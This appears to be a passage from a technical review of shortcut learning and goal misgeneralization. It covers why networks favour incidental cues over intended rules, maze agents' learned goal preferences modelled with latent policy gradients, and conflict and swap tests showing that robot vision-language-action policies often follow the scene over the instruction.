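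For the robot, ignoring the instruction adds at most H(l|v) bits per episode. Suppose there are two possible tasks, and that a shortcut takes almost no bits to describe while the general rule takes 10,000. If the scene predicts the instruction 95% of the time, the general rule gives the shorter total description after about 35,000 episodes. At 99% this takes about 124,000 episodes, and at 99.9% about 880,000. If the scene always predicts the instruction, the shortcut stays shorter no matter how much data there is.

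A network can also keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. With 100 conflict cases among 10,000 episodes, identifying the exceptions takes about 800 bits, far fewer than the general rule takes. This policy would fit the training data perfectly but still follow the scene in every new conflict case.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour and a watermark along the right edge of the image also predicted the answer. Colour was easy to use but usually less reliable than the digit's shape. The watermark was more reliable than the shape, but the network had to memorize a bank of patterns to use it. The researchers varied the reliability of the cues and the size of the bank, and calculated the amount of data at which the network should switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed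 switching points correlated at 0.976 across all the variations. The networks switched gradually, though, and used a mixture of cues around the switching point.

To estimate a rule's description length, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the cues except the one they wanted to measure, so that a network could learn only that one. They then added up how much worse the network predicted new examples during training than after it. A rule is simple by this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it. An engineer could estimate R for an instruction-following policy in the same way. The estimate would apply only to that network and training method, since a different optimizer or a pretrained network could learn the rule from fewer examples.

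### Gradient starvation

Description length doesn't explain how training learns one rule and not the others. One mechanism is gradient starvation, which can make a small early advantage for one cue decisive.

If a network chooses between C and D and is trained, as in behaviour cloning, to minimise −log of the probability it gives the correct answer, then for each example the gradient on every weight contains the same factor, 1 minus that probability. The network initially gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so this factor starts at 0.5.

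Both cues predict the answer, so the weights on both begin to grow. Suppose the viewpoint's weights grow a little faster. In a network with several layers, each layer learns to use a feature faster when the other layers already pass it on well, so the lead widens. Eventually the network can give the correct answer a probability of 99.3% from the viewpoint alone. The shared factor has then fallen to 0.0067, about 1/75 of its starting value. The instruction is as informative as before, but its weights have almost stopped growing because there is hardly any error left to correct.

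On a conflict case, the same network gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.7%, so the error is large again and the factor is 0.993. That one example influences the weights about 148 times as much as an ordinary example.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation". It shows mathematically, for a simplified network, that a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature present in only some of them. In its experiment with photographs, the dog pictures were brighter than the cat pictures, and the trained network classified them by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with points on a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the two classes. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight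 line could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate.

The viewpoint's head start could come from its scale. In Xing and colleagues' linear model, a cue's initial gradient depends on its covariance with the correct output, which depends on the cue's scale. Moving a cue's values in two sub-datasets twice as far apart roughly doubles the cue's initial gradient. In the small linear example above, a cue three times as large ends up supplying nine times as much of the output, because both its value and its weight are three times as large.

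In LIBERO, Xing and colleagues also paired each of two ranges of camera angles with its own set of object positions and varied how far apart the ranges were. All three policies they tested relied more on the viewpoint when the ranges were farther apart, including π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. Xing and colleagues suggest that this explains why policies trained on Open X-Embodiment neglect language, because the images in its sub-datasets differ much more than the instructions do. This is plausible but unproven, because they measured images and text with separate pretrained encoders, and distances inside a robot policy may be quite different.

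Image classifiers also seem to favour incidental cues when those cues have large variance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) analyses images of coloured digits in which colour matches the label 90% of the time. The difference between the two colours accounts for 25.43% of the variance in the images. The paper argues that networks learn such high-variance features first, and that these are often backgrounds or colours.

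### Two cues and one winner

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known controlled experiment, which Harshay Shah and colleagues ran in 2020. Each image in one class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each image in the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half of the image was enough to classify it correctly every time. All the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle didn't change their answers. Larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combining several networks made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape* reports that networks that do use the vehicles can be found by treating the leading spectral components of a network as its most important features.

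That experiment fits almost every measure of simplicity, since telling 0 from 1 is easier than telling cars from trucks by any of them. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, separated the measures better. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit. A rule that checks ten pixel positions is much shorter than one that recognizes handwriting. They tested a small image network on conflict cases, where the pixel's position matched a different digit from the handwritten one.

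Which cue the network followed depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain version that uses small batches of data, the network mostly followed the handwriting, even after 100 passes through the data. With Muon, an optimizer that gives all directions of a weight update equal strength, it ended up mostly following the pixel. SGD tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first, and a single pixel is a weak pattern compared with a whole digit. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD relied on it more than Muon did.

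So the shorter rule lost under SGD, and changing either the optimizer or the brightness of one pixel changed the result. This is hard to reconcile with explanations that ignore the course of training. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggests that a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more combinations of parameters produce it and training is more likely to find one. But SGD and Muon trained the same network, so the number of combinations was the same for both and doesn't easily explain why their results differed. A commenter on the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more, and the pixel experiment supports that view.

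The optimizer's effect varies with the data. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Their artificial data had two informative dimensions, one of which was enough for a straight line to separate the classes fairly well. Gradient descent used only that dimension, while Adam used both. Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on six benchmark datasets with misleading cues. But Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam could do worse than SGD when the misleading pixel was faint.

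The small linear example shows why a policy trained with Adam relies more evenly on the two cues. Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight changes by the same amount. When the viewpoint signal is three times as strong as the instruction, both weights reach 0.25, and the viewpoint supplies 75% of the output instead of 90%. The policy still follows the viewpoint when the two conflict.

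Paren's experiments varied both the reliability and the difficulty of the cues. One cue was the parity of eight bits and predicted the label 85% of the time. The other was the parity of 6 to 12 bits and predicted the label 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, both transformers and plain feedforward networks learned the better cue in every case. In another experiment, five easy cues were each right 60% of the time and one hard cue was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but they struggled to learn the hard cue when it had ten or more bits, unless the easy cues had only two bits each. They had apparently memorized the examples that the easy cues didn't predict.

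Many trained networks don't follow a single cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained image classifiers on real photographs with misleading cues and found that their answers often differed from what the shortcut alone would give, because the networks also used other features. In the robot's case, a mixture could behave like the AND or OR rule, so showing that a policy uses the instruction doesn't show that it ignores the viewpoint. A network can also retain information it doesn't act on. Dragutinović and colleagues could read both the digit and the pixel from their networks' last hidden layer throughout training.

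### What pretraining changes

A network that has already learned to find objects by name doesn't have to learn that skill again during fine-tuning. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining therefore shortens the description of a complex rule, so the network adopts it with less data. In the lookup calculation, reducing R from 10,000 to 1,000 bits lowers the break-even point with 16 behaviours from 2,500 scenes to 250. Pretraining can also shorten the description of the shortcut, because a network that already recognizes rooms and camera angles needs little further training to use them.

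*APT* provides some evidence that pretraining helps robots follow instructions. Its method first trains the action expert on images and movements with the language hidden, then adds the instructions. On a pick-and-place benchmark, this raised success with objects the robot hadn't seen in training from 56% to 84%, and success with familiar objects from 88% to 98%. The first stage trains the kind of vision-only policy that Xu and colleagues describe as a shortcut, so starting from such a policy doesn't necessarily prevent a network from learning to use language later. However, the benchmark picks the target at random from four objects, so a policy that ignores the instruction would usually fail there. Some of the improvement may also come from better control of the arm.

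In a harder test, the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene. The best version of *APT* succeeded 62% of the time in one set of tasks but only 12% to 20% in the other three. π0, which is also pretrained, scored zero in all four.

The cue an image classifier prefers can vary with its field of application. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much performance suffered. Convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, relied mainly on local shape, although researchers had long believed them to be inherently biased toward texture. Modern architectures and training methods reduced the reliance on local shape considerably. Models for everyday photographs depended most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial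 images more on texture. An engineer therefore can't assume that a ranking of cues from one domain holds in another.

### When the simplest rule is the intended one

Simplicity bias helps when the alternative to the intended rule is memorizing many examples. Paren's networks learned a 16-bit parity rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, although they could have memorized those examples instead.

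Dragutinović and colleagues found the same thing in a task that resembles combining instructions with scenes. A network received one of four numbers in any of seven input formats and had to give the matching answer in any of seven output formats. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs, and the network was large enough to memorize each pair separately. When trained with SGD, it learned one shared rule and answered correctly for the 35 pairs it had never seen. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the training pairs just as well but failed on the others.

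Under SGD, a shared rule grows faster than a memorized answer because every training pair contributes to the rule's gradient, while a memorized answer gets its gradient only from its own pair. This is a second reason to combine goals freely with other features of the context, because each new combination adds to the training signal for the general rule as well as giving the model more to memorize. The simplified Muon removes this difference in speed. In another test, a small transformer had to continue counting sequences with a step size it hadn't seen. It succeeded when trained with SGD and failed with Muon, Adam and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Developers train most large models with optimizers of this kind, so they can't assume that SGD's preference for shared rules will carry over.

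Training favours an incidental cue over the intended rule when the cue is compact and reliable. A camera angle, a table colour or the look of a particular laboratory takes only a few values, so a small lookup table is enough to link these values to tasks. Xing and colleagues analysed a selection of Open X-Embodiment with 27 sub-datasets. Even a dataset of a million episodes can leave a policy with only a few dozen backgrounds to memorize.

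More data can even lead a network away from the intended rule. In Marty and colleagues' experiment with watermarks, the networks relied on the shape of the digit at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, memorizing the watermarks became worthwhile, and the networks switched to them. The switch took more data when there were more watermarks to memorize. Simplicity bias thus protected the intended rule over a range of dataset sizes, and the upper limit of that range depended on how much an incidental cue could improve the predictions and how hard it was to learn.

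## Predicting the learned goal from salient features and training history

The goal an agent learns depends partly on how salient each feature is and partly on what it learned in earlier training. Brown and Young measured both effects in maze agents. They then built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training.

The agents receive no instruction. Each sees a picture of an 8 × 8 maze and learns by reinforcement to reach an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. The reward is 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. The ambiguity between colour and shape is a case of goal aliasing.

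### What the agents preferred

The goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. That gave 12 agents with one training stage and 96 with two, or 108 in all. They trained more agents for the prediction work, bringing the total to 298. Many of these additional agents trained in mazes that also held a distractor object with no effect on the reward.

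In the tests, each maze held two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. Adding green and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent across pairs, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, where a larger difference in scores means a more lopsided choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent trained only to find red crosses therefore had something close to a ranking of all 24 objects.

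Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence. Among the exceptions, the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of the trained features. The maze walls were also black, so black was a poor guide to the goal's location.

Values from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had brought any reward in the second stage. (Later training can also fail to remove earlier behaviour in language models.) When the two goals shared a feature, that feature's value grew, and the new feature gained much less value than it would have without the first stage. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, since the feature learned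 earlier leaves little error for the new one to correct. Their learning curves fit that explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but sometimes it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young call their prediction method latent policy gradients. The agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters, but the method tracks only ten numbers, the latent variables w, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The object's value to the agent is a linear function of these features:

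V = φ · Sw

The diagonal entries of the saliency matrix S mainly determine how readily training raises the value of each feature. The off-diagonal entries allow training on one feature to change the value of another, an effect Brown and Young had observed in the agents. Given objects a and b, the simulated agent reaches a with probability exp(V_a) / (exp(V_a) + exp(V_b) + 1), where the 1 represents reaching neither.

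The method then simulates training on the ten numbers. It adjusts w by gradient ascent so that the agent reaches its training goal more often. A bonus for keeping the outcome uncertain, weighted by a constant τ, stops the goal's value from growing without limit. Without a distractor, the gradient is zero when the goal's value is 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target value is 1.43, and at that value the simulated agent reaches a lone goal 81% of the time.

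Every step of this training moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ. That direction is perpendicular to the hyperplane (a flat surface in ten dimensions) on which the goal's value is exactly 1/τ. Training to convergence therefore takes w to the nearest point on the hyperplane, which is what projection means:

w_new = w_old + (1/τ − V_old) / |Sᵀφ|² × Sᵀφ

Here V_old is the goal's value before the training stage. A second stage projects w again, onto the hyperplane for the second goal. Each stage makes the smallest change to w that reaches its goal's hyperplane, so old values tend to persist. If the new goal already has a high value because it shares features with the old one, w hardly changes.

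### A worked example

Suppose S has a 2 on the diagonal for every shape, a 1 for every colour and zeros elsewhere, and w starts at zero. If we measure values in units of 1/τ, a fully trained goal has a value of 1.

The agent first trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ has a 2 for the cross and a 1 for red, and its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5, so w becomes 2/5 for the cross and 1/5 for red. Calculating the values multiplies these weights by S again, so the cross contributes 2 × 2/5 = 4/5 and red contributes 1 × 1/5 = 1/5. A blue cross, which shares only the goal's shape, therefore gets 4/5 of the goal's value, and a red ring, which shares only its colour, gets 1/5. Because salience enters the calculation twice, a feature that is twice as salient gets four times the value.

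The same agent now trains on a blue cross, which already has a value of 4/5. Training divides the remaining 1/5 in the same proportion as before, so the cross gains another 4/25 and blue gains 1/25. If the agent had trained only on the blue cross, blue would have gained 1/5, five times as much.

| Training | Cross | Red | Blue | Red cross in total | Blue cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
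| Red cross only | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Blue cross only | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 24/25 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 29/25 | 1 |
| Both at once | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |

After both stages, the agent still slightly prefers the red cross to the blue cross, which it trained on last. With the fitted τ, it would choose the red one in about 56% of the episodes in which it reached either cross.

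If the second goal had been a blue ring, which shares no feature with the red cross, training on it would have left the values of red and the cross unchanged, and the order of the stages wouldn't have mattered. Consistent with this, Brown and Young saw strong order effects in their experiments only between goals that shared a feature.

The fitted matrix is less simple than diag(2,1). Its effective learning rates, the diagonal entries of SSᵀ, are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red has a higher rate than the diamond, which explains why the agent trained on a red diamond went for red things.

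The fitted matrix also shows how much the first stage can limit a salient feature's share of the goal's value. With w again starting at zero, training on a red cross alone gives the cross 67% of the value. Training on a red diamond first leaves the cross with 25% and red with 75%. Likewise, the real agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than the one trained only on a red cross, and its preference for red grew.

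### Blocking in animal learning

Brown and Young took inspiration from the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, which describes how animals learn that a cue predicts a reward. As Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, sets out, the model predicts the reward by adding up the strengths of all the cues present. Each of those cues then changes as follows:

new strength = old strength + α × (reward − summed strength of all cues present)

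Here α is a learning rate. Suppose a tone already predicts food perfectly, and a light then appears with it. There is no error left to learn from, so the light gains no strength, an effect called blocking. In a related effect, overshadowing, two new cues that appear together each end up weaker than if the animal had learned them separately. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* adds that the model has separate salience terms that multiply each update, so a more salient cue takes a larger share.

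With a diagonal S and no distractors, latent policy gradients ends at the same values as a Rescorla-Wagner model whose saliences are the squares of the entries in S, here 4 and 1. The split into 4/5 and 1/5 is an example of overshadowing, and blue's value of 1/25 is an example of blocking. The standard animal experiment on blocking first trains one cue by itself. Here, blocking is only partial because the first stage trained the shape together with a colour, which left the shape one fifth short of the full value.

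Blocking can make an animal rely on a weak cue instead of a strong one if it learns the weak cue first. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to recognize a tree by its shape in a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel keeps using the shape and learns little about the smell. Similarly, the maze agent that had learned "red" from a diamond learned little about the cross, even though the cross was the most salient shape.

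The analogy offers limited support, because psychologists disagree about when blocking occurs. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports that Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce blocking in 15 experiments. Soto replied that many of those experiments used cues from the same sense, for which newer theories predict weak blocking or none. Seraganian (2022) also defends the effect in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objecting, among other things, that the experiments relied on a single control procedure.

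The Rescorla-Wagner model also fails to explain backward blocking, in which an animal learns that two cues together predict a reward, then trains on one of them alone, and its response to the absent cue weakens. Latent policy gradients with a diagonal S can't reproduce this either, because training never changes the value of a feature that is missing from the maze. Off-diagonal entries can change it, but by an amount that doesn't depend on whether the two features had appeared together before.

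### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers (S, τ and a starting value for w) to the choices of all 298 agents. They scored predictions by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. They also fitted the method to the one-stage agents alone and used that fit to predict the two-stage agents' choices.

| Version of the method | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
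|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The percentages leave out near-ties and depend on how one treats episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When Brown and Young removed that outcome and rescaled the others, the full method's accuracy fell to 79.0%. Overfitting doesn't seem to be a problem, since the loss rose only to 0.153 for agents held out of the fit. No method that adds up feature values could get the loss below 0.125, even with separate values fitted to each agent's own choices.

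Earlier training clearly matters, because the version of the model that considers only the last stage predicts much worse. The evidence that order matters is weaker, because the version that ignores order predicts nearly as well, and Brown and Young concede that their model may not fully capture order effects.

The worked example suggests one reason the difference is small. Training on both crosses at once gives each colour 1/9, instead of 1/5 for red and 1/25 for blue, but the cross has most of the value either way, so few choices change. Order should also make little difference for many of the agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 trained on the same goal twice. The other 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature. An average over all agents therefore understates the error for an engineer whose second training stage reuses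 a salient feature from the first.

All the agents used one kind of convolutional network and one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, in one kind of maze. The ranking of features may not carry over even to similar mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, also trained convolutional networks with PPO, and in their mazes the agents usually followed colour rather than shape. The agents learned to reach a yellow line, and when they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, most chose the gem.

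"Colour" was a misleading description of what these agents had learned. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line, probably because they had learned to use the green channel. An engineer who lists "yellow" as a single feature would misread this as a preference for shape. A saliency matrix has to use features that the network distinguishes, and these may not match the words people use.

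The goal an agent learns also depends on chance. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and argue that the many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. That is reasonable for average effects, but it doesn't show how much one agent would change if retrained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to measure this variation. With plain black backgrounds, agents that differed only in their seed split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so retraining a handful of times would probably miss such an agent.

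### When the surroundings select the goal

Latent policy gradients gives an object the same value wherever it appears. But the surroundings may affect which goal an agent pursues. Dorn et al. proposed this hypothesis, which they called implicit goal conditioning, in 2023 to explain their agents' mixture of goals.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, measured an effect of this kind in the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right of a maze. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of those distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after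 Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps along the path, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to make the agent more likely to go to it.

Brown and Young averaged over random mazes, so effects of position would mostly cancel out in their data. Instructions would be harder for their model to handle. If an object's value is a sum of separate contributions, the word "red" in an instruction adds the same amount to every object in the maze and can't change which one the agent prefers. To describe an agent that follows instructions, the model would need interaction terms, so that "red" raises the value of red objects only. Brown and Young tried adding interactions between an object's features, which reduced the diagonal model's loss from 0.177 to 0.161. But their agents had no instructions to follow, so we don't yet know whether the method can predict a binding.

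## Testing which rule a trained system has learned

Testing on held-out episodes from the training distribution can't distinguish between rules that fit the training data, and a few conflict cases hardly change this. If 1% of the data are conflict cases, a held-out set of 500 episodes contains about five, and a policy that always follows the scene still scores about 99%.

Changing the input doesn't help identify which rule a system has learned if the correct action stays the same. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the robot-control model π0.5 on the four LIBERO suites. It succeeded in 96% of trials on average, with both the standard instructions and paraphrased ones. When they swapped the positions of objects, so that the same instruction required a different movement, success fell to 27%.

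To find the rule, an engineer can remove a cue, set cues in conflict, or swap cues between contexts.

### Removing a cue

If a system still does the right task after an engineer removes the instruction, something else in the context is enough to select the goal. The implications depend on whether the engineer removed the instruction before or after training.

In pilot experiments, Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on camera images alone and compared it with the same model trained with instructions.

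| Benchmark | Success when trained without instructions | Success when trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Because LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores the instruction can complete the requested task in at most about a tenth of trials. The image-only model succeeded at about that rate.

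The models that did well without instructions had also been trained without them. Their scores show that a policy can pass most of these tests without language, but not how a model trained with instructions chooses its task. Lian and colleagues nonetheless present these results as evidence that standard models often learn to act on vision alone. They also trained a model with instructions on all four suites, and it must have used the instructions on LIBERO-Goal, since it couldn't have reached 97.4% there otherwise.

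Another of their experiments used recordings of real robots. The image-only model reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model, which was also trained with instructions. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the image-only model had almost no success, while the full model scored 55.2%. So the instructions made a large difference to the full model, even though the training losses were fairly close.

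Removing the instruction after training tests the full model directly. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports that, without the instruction, average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. The paper describes all three models as keeping high performance, which isn't true of π0.

A model that succeeds without an instruction may still follow one when given it. Without an instruction, π0.5's grasps clustered around the object from the training task. When the instruction named a different object, some of the grasps moved to that object. The scene may therefore act partly as a fallback cue when there is no instruction.

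Failure without an instruction is ambiguous too, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input. π0 completed only 15.6% of LIBERO's long tasks with no instruction. When given an instruction for a different long task, it still completed the familiar one in 63.1% of trials. Its low success rate without an instruction therefore doesn't show that it had been using the instruction to choose its goal. It may just have needed some text to work normally.

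### Setting cues in conflict

A conflict test puts the system in a situation where the instruction and the incidental cue indicate different goals. If the system competently pursues the incidental cue's goal, that cue outweighed the instruction in that context. The result doesn't show that the system ignores instructions everywhere, nor does it show which feature of the scene was responsible.

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language*, keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot a different, feasible instruction. Its 50 tasks cover objects that were only part of the background in training (15 tasks), other alternative objects (10), long tasks with new targets (10), and objects missing from the fine-tuning data (15). The table below shows averages over the four suites, with 50 trials per task for each model. The last column is calculated assuming that no trial completed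 both tasks.

| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the familiar task | Completed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 21.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 25.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% | 46.9% |

The middle column is the best evidence that a model learned the wrong rule. Many of the instructed tasks were new to the models, so the low scores in the first column could partly reflect a lack of skill. But a lack of skill doesn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT completed the familiar task in almost four out of five trials when told to do something else.

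To separate the two causes, the researchers removed the familiar task's object from the scenes in the background-object suite and repeated the same instructions. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it had the skill for many of the tasks it had failed. OpenVLA-OFT rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%. It probably had both a wrong rule and little ability to do the new tasks. (The paper also proposes a way to strengthen the instruction's influence when the robot runs.)

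Newer models have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues changed the requested task on the four LIBERO suites, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 20% of trials, down from 93% in standard trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 26%. *π0.7* (2026) uses conflict tests in which the instruction goes against a robot's habits. In the training data, the robot clears a table by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and in the test the robot is told to do the reverse. The paper reports that π0.7 follows instructions significantly better overall than π0.5 and π0.6, so results for one model may not hold for its successor.

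The same tests work when the instruction is the incidental cue. Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, trained a model to predict where coloured shapes would lie after a push. The model also received an instruction such as "move the red block to the left of the blue block". Its predictions gave the correct spatial relation 90% of the time with the instruction but only 27% of the time without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the instruction named a false relation, the predictions matched the instruction in 94.5% of 256 cases and the scene in 2.3%. The model had been copying the answer from the instruction. Wang and colleagues also ran the tests on a model they had built to copy, to confirm that the tests would detect copying.

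### Swapping cues between contexts

A conflict test can use instructions or objects that the system has never encountered. In a swap test, the engineer exchanges the cues of two training contexts, so each cue is familiar and only the pairings are new. If the robot with two viewpoints consistently follows one of the four rules that fit its training data, testing it on both swapped pairings shows which one.

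In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran swap tests on several models fine-tuned on the same two tasks, each with its own camera angle. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the other task's bowl.

| Model | Success on training pairings | Success on swapped pairings | Shortcuts on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
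| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |

π0 and SmolVLA both fail the swap test when judged by success rate, but for different reasons. π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time because it had learned the wrong rule. SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl, but it mostly couldn't complete the task from the swapped viewpoint.

The scoring, though, counts a failed attempt at the other task as a shortcut but gives no credit for a failed attempt at the instructed task. Some of SmolVLA's failures may have been attempts at the right bowl.

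Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, got a similar result by swapping tasks and viewpoints. Their baseline model never completed the instructed task and had a shortcut score of 0.73. They conclude that the model was substituting one task for another, not just struggling with an unfamiliar view.

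When several incidental cues change together, a swap test can't separate their effects. Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA-V1 on a real two-armed robot to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left. With the colours swapped, it succeeded in 57.5% of trials and took the shortcut in 17.5%. They then trained it on demonstrations in which a blue towel also appeared in the background with the purple cup. With both cues swapped, it took the shortcut every time. The towel evidently mattered, but testing whether it was enough by itself would require swapping it separately from the cup.

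Swapping the positions of objects, like moving the cheese in the maze, tests for goal aliasing. When Chen and colleagues exchanged the target with another object, π0.5 usually reached for whatever stood in the target's old place (25 of 30 trials). When they instead moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm mostly followed it (also 25 of 30). When they exchanged the objects and then moved the wrong one by 10 centimetres, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position in all nine trials. π0.5 had apparently learned to use the instruction to choose a region of the table, and vision to find the object there.

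Gerigk and colleagues also devised a measure that doesn't require running the robot. They give the model the first camera image with a swapped instruction and record the internal state from which it will compute its movements. They then compare this state with the model's average states for the two training pairings:

action margin = (distance to the state for the instructed task − distance to the state for the incidental cue) / distance between those two states

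A positive value means that the state is closer to the one associated with the incidental cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the action margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. An engineer could use the margin to choose which models to test on a robot, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

### Scoring a conflict test

A success rate combines two kinds of failure, so an engineer should count at least three outcomes: success on the instructed goal, success on the incidental cue's goal, and success on neither. Suppose three systems each face 100 swapped trials, 50 for each of the two pairings. The counts are invented, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

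| System | Instructed goal | Incidental cue's goal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 (2–10%) | 88 (80–93%) | 8 (4–15%) |
| Q | 12 (7–20%) | 3 (1–8%) | 85 (77–91%) |
| R | 48 (38–58%) | 44 (35–54%) | 8 (4–15%) |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which behaves well for small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For P's 88 trials out of 100, the formula gives an interval of 80% to 93%.

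P and Q have similar success rates but need different remedies, because P has learned the wrong rule while Q mostly fails at both goals. In the 15 trials where Q completed a goal, it was the instructed one 12 times. That suggests Q follows the instruction when it can, although with so few trials the interval runs from 55% to 93%.

Adding the results of the two pairings together can make R look as if it picks a cue at random when it is following a consistent rule. Suppose that when told C from viewpoint B, R did C in 46 of 50 trials, and when told D from viewpoint A, it did D in only 2 and C in 43. Then R is following the AND rule, under which it does D only if both cues point to D. An engineer should therefore always report the two pairings separately.

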